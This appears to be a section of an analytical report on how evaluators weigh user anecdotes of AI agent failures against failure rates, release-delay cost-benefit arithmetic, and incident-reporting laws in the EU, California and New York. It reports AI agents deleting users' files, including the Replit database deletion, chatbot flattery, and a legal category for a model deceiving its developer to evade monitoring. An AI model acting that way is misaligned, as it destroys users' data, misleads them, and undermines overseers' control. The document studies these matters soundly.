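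A survey of randomly selected users includes people who never report problems. Suppose an agent has 500,000 users, and 12 of 2,000 surveyed at random say that it deleted files they wanted in the past year. That is 0.6% of the sample, which implies about 3,000 users overall, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1,600 to 5,200. If 60 users posted publicly about such losses, evaluators can also estimate that about 2% of affected users post, a figure they usually have to guess.

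Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from providers for harms that are very common or too private to report. Surveys are much worse for rare failures. If 1 user in 100,000 has lost files because of an AI agent, a survey of 2,000 will almost certainly find nobody. If 3 people in 1,000 wrongly blame the agent, the same survey will produce about 6 false reports, which would be half the total if 12 people reported losing files. Users also can't report failures they never noticed.

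### Acting before the rate is known

Ruth got her files back because she looked within 30 days. Other users may have lost files without noticing yet, and the evaluator's log search could take weeks. The evaluator should warn them as soon as he has reproduced the failure, and perhaps make the agent ask before it deletes cloud files. Both measures take little effort and are easy to undo.

Delaying a release costs more, so it needs stronger evidence. Suppose a two-week delay would cost $1 million and let the company fix a suspected fault. If the fault is real, releasing the update without the fix would destroy the files of 5,000 users, at an average loss of $1,000 each, or $5 million in total. The delay is worth its cost when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. A few well-documented reports from unconnected users could easily justify an estimate that high.

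If users can restore their files and lose only $50 worth of time, the harm falls to $250,000, and the delay isn't worth it even if the fault is certain. If the harm could reach $100 million, a 1% chance of the fault is enough to justify the delay. An investigation costing $10,000 needs only a 0.2% chance of preventing the original $5 million loss, so a single credible report can justify an investigation even when the fault is far too unlikely to justify a delay.

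This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and the hard part is estimating the inputs. A dollar figure is also a poor way to represent a death, but a company that refuses to compare costs still does so implicitly when it picks a release date.

Delaying updates over user complaints can cost more than it saves if too many of the complaints are false alarms. Suppose a company ships 50 updates a year, 2 of which have a serious fault, and delays any update that draws a few credible complaints from early users. This rule stops both faulty updates, but it also stops 10% of the other 48, or about 5. At $1 million each, the seven delays cost $7 million and prevent $10 million of harm. If the rule stopped 20% of the good updates, there would be about 12 delays, which would cost about $12 million and prevent the same $10 million of harm. Companies should therefore count their false alarms. This includes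 OpenAI, which has promised to block launches over testers' impressions.

The argument for acting early on anecdotes is strongest when people would be harmed while evaluators waited for enough cases to estimate a rate. OpenAI's irregularities in May came before the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has since sued the company and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is an allegation, and hindsight makes it more persuasive. We know about the warning signs in May because an attack followed, and we don't know how often similar signs at OpenAI or elsewhere led to nothing.

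Governments face a slower version of the same choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because making rules too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious risks. It favours laws that produce more evidence, which seems right when the alternative is to wait for scandals.

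Popularity is still a poor guide to which anecdotes evaluators should investigate. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 news reports per incident in their database, and interesting stories attract more coverage than dull ones. An evaluator who follows the coverage will spend his time on strange, eye-catching failures and may never get to a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses without attracting attention.

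Evaluators could reduce this problem by ranking reports on severity, reversibility and the number of people exposed, without seeing how often each has been shared. They could also investigate some reports picked at random. If an evaluator can investigate ten reports a month and picks two of them at random, he would gradually learn what his ranking overlooks. This is untested for AI, but it takes little effort.

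Publicity has some value. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the Replit database deletion first became public on X and that the attention forced the company to update its agent. Private complaints might have taken longer. A viral post can also prompt other victims to share their logs, but because these arrive after the post, they don't count as independent evidence of how common the problem is.

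### Telling the public

When the evaluator publishes his findings, most readers will remember Ruth's story better than the rate of 1 in 4,000. He can report them together: "Ruth lost 1,912 files and recovered them. This happens in about 1 session in 4,000." The experiments on medical decisions suggest that this will help, though their results differ on whether it can cancel the effect of her story.

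Ruth's case may also be unrepresentative. If the users in the five sampled failures lost between 3 and 90 files each, hers is far worse than usual. The evaluator could describe one of the five, chosen at random, and then mention Ruth's as the worst he knows of. He should include the worst case because people deciding whether to make backups need to know how bad a failure can get.

Companies that publish success stories should disclose how they chose them. For example, a company might write, "We emailed 20,000 users to ask how our chatbot had helped them. We received 300 replies and chose these three." It should also disclose any payment and the number of people who complained. Readers could then see that they can learn almost nothing about a typical user from the stories.

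There is little evidence that notes disclosing how anecdotes were selected change readers' minds. People in the experiment on false stories were still slightly influenced by stories they knew to be worthless, so these notes may have a limited effect. No study in this area has tested disclosure on testimonials about AI. Disclosure is still worthwhile, because sceptical readers and journalists can't allow for selection they don't know about.

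### What companies must report

If companies had to report their failures, evaluators would depend less on people like Ruth. The EU and California already have laws that require some reporting, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but all three laws cover few companies and few kinds of failure. The table shows the status of each law in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
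|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
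| Status | Partly postponed | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, go to national authorities (Article 73), while reports involving the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office (Article 55). Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would call serious.

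The EU has also given companies more time. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes in June 2026, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others from August 2028. Incident reporting is in a separate part of the Act, so these dates alone don't determine when Article 73 reports will start to arrive.

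Companies also seem unsure what the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require of them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required. By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The American laws apply to developers of "frontier models". New York defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model may therefore not have to report anything.

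The California and New York laws, and a similar one passed by Illinois, define a critical safety incident identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

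A California official told lawmakers in August that even the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Reports are supposed to help establish whether a model was deceptive and how much danger it revealed, but the law makes reporting depend on those answers. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may not have them until somebody has investigated.

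California's emergency office replies that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. But the reports are short, so a lower threshold needn't be much of a burden. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous abilities or security failures, even when nobody has been hurt, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

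New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state opened a registration website for large developers on 10 November, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, as EconoTimes reports in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, but Bot Mutiny notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside evaluators won't be able to request them.

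Evaluators might not learn much from New York's incident reports even if they could read them. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists the four things a report must contain: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Reports don't have to include the number of sessions, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them alone.

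Ruth's lost files would fall outside all the American laws and probably the European one, even if 1,000 people a month lost files the same way. Most of the deletions, bad medical advice and flattery that users have complained about would too. To assess these failures, evaluators will still need users' reports and whatever data companies volunteer.

California's first annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may contain very little. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the report lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, any incidents fell below the threshold, or companies failed to report.
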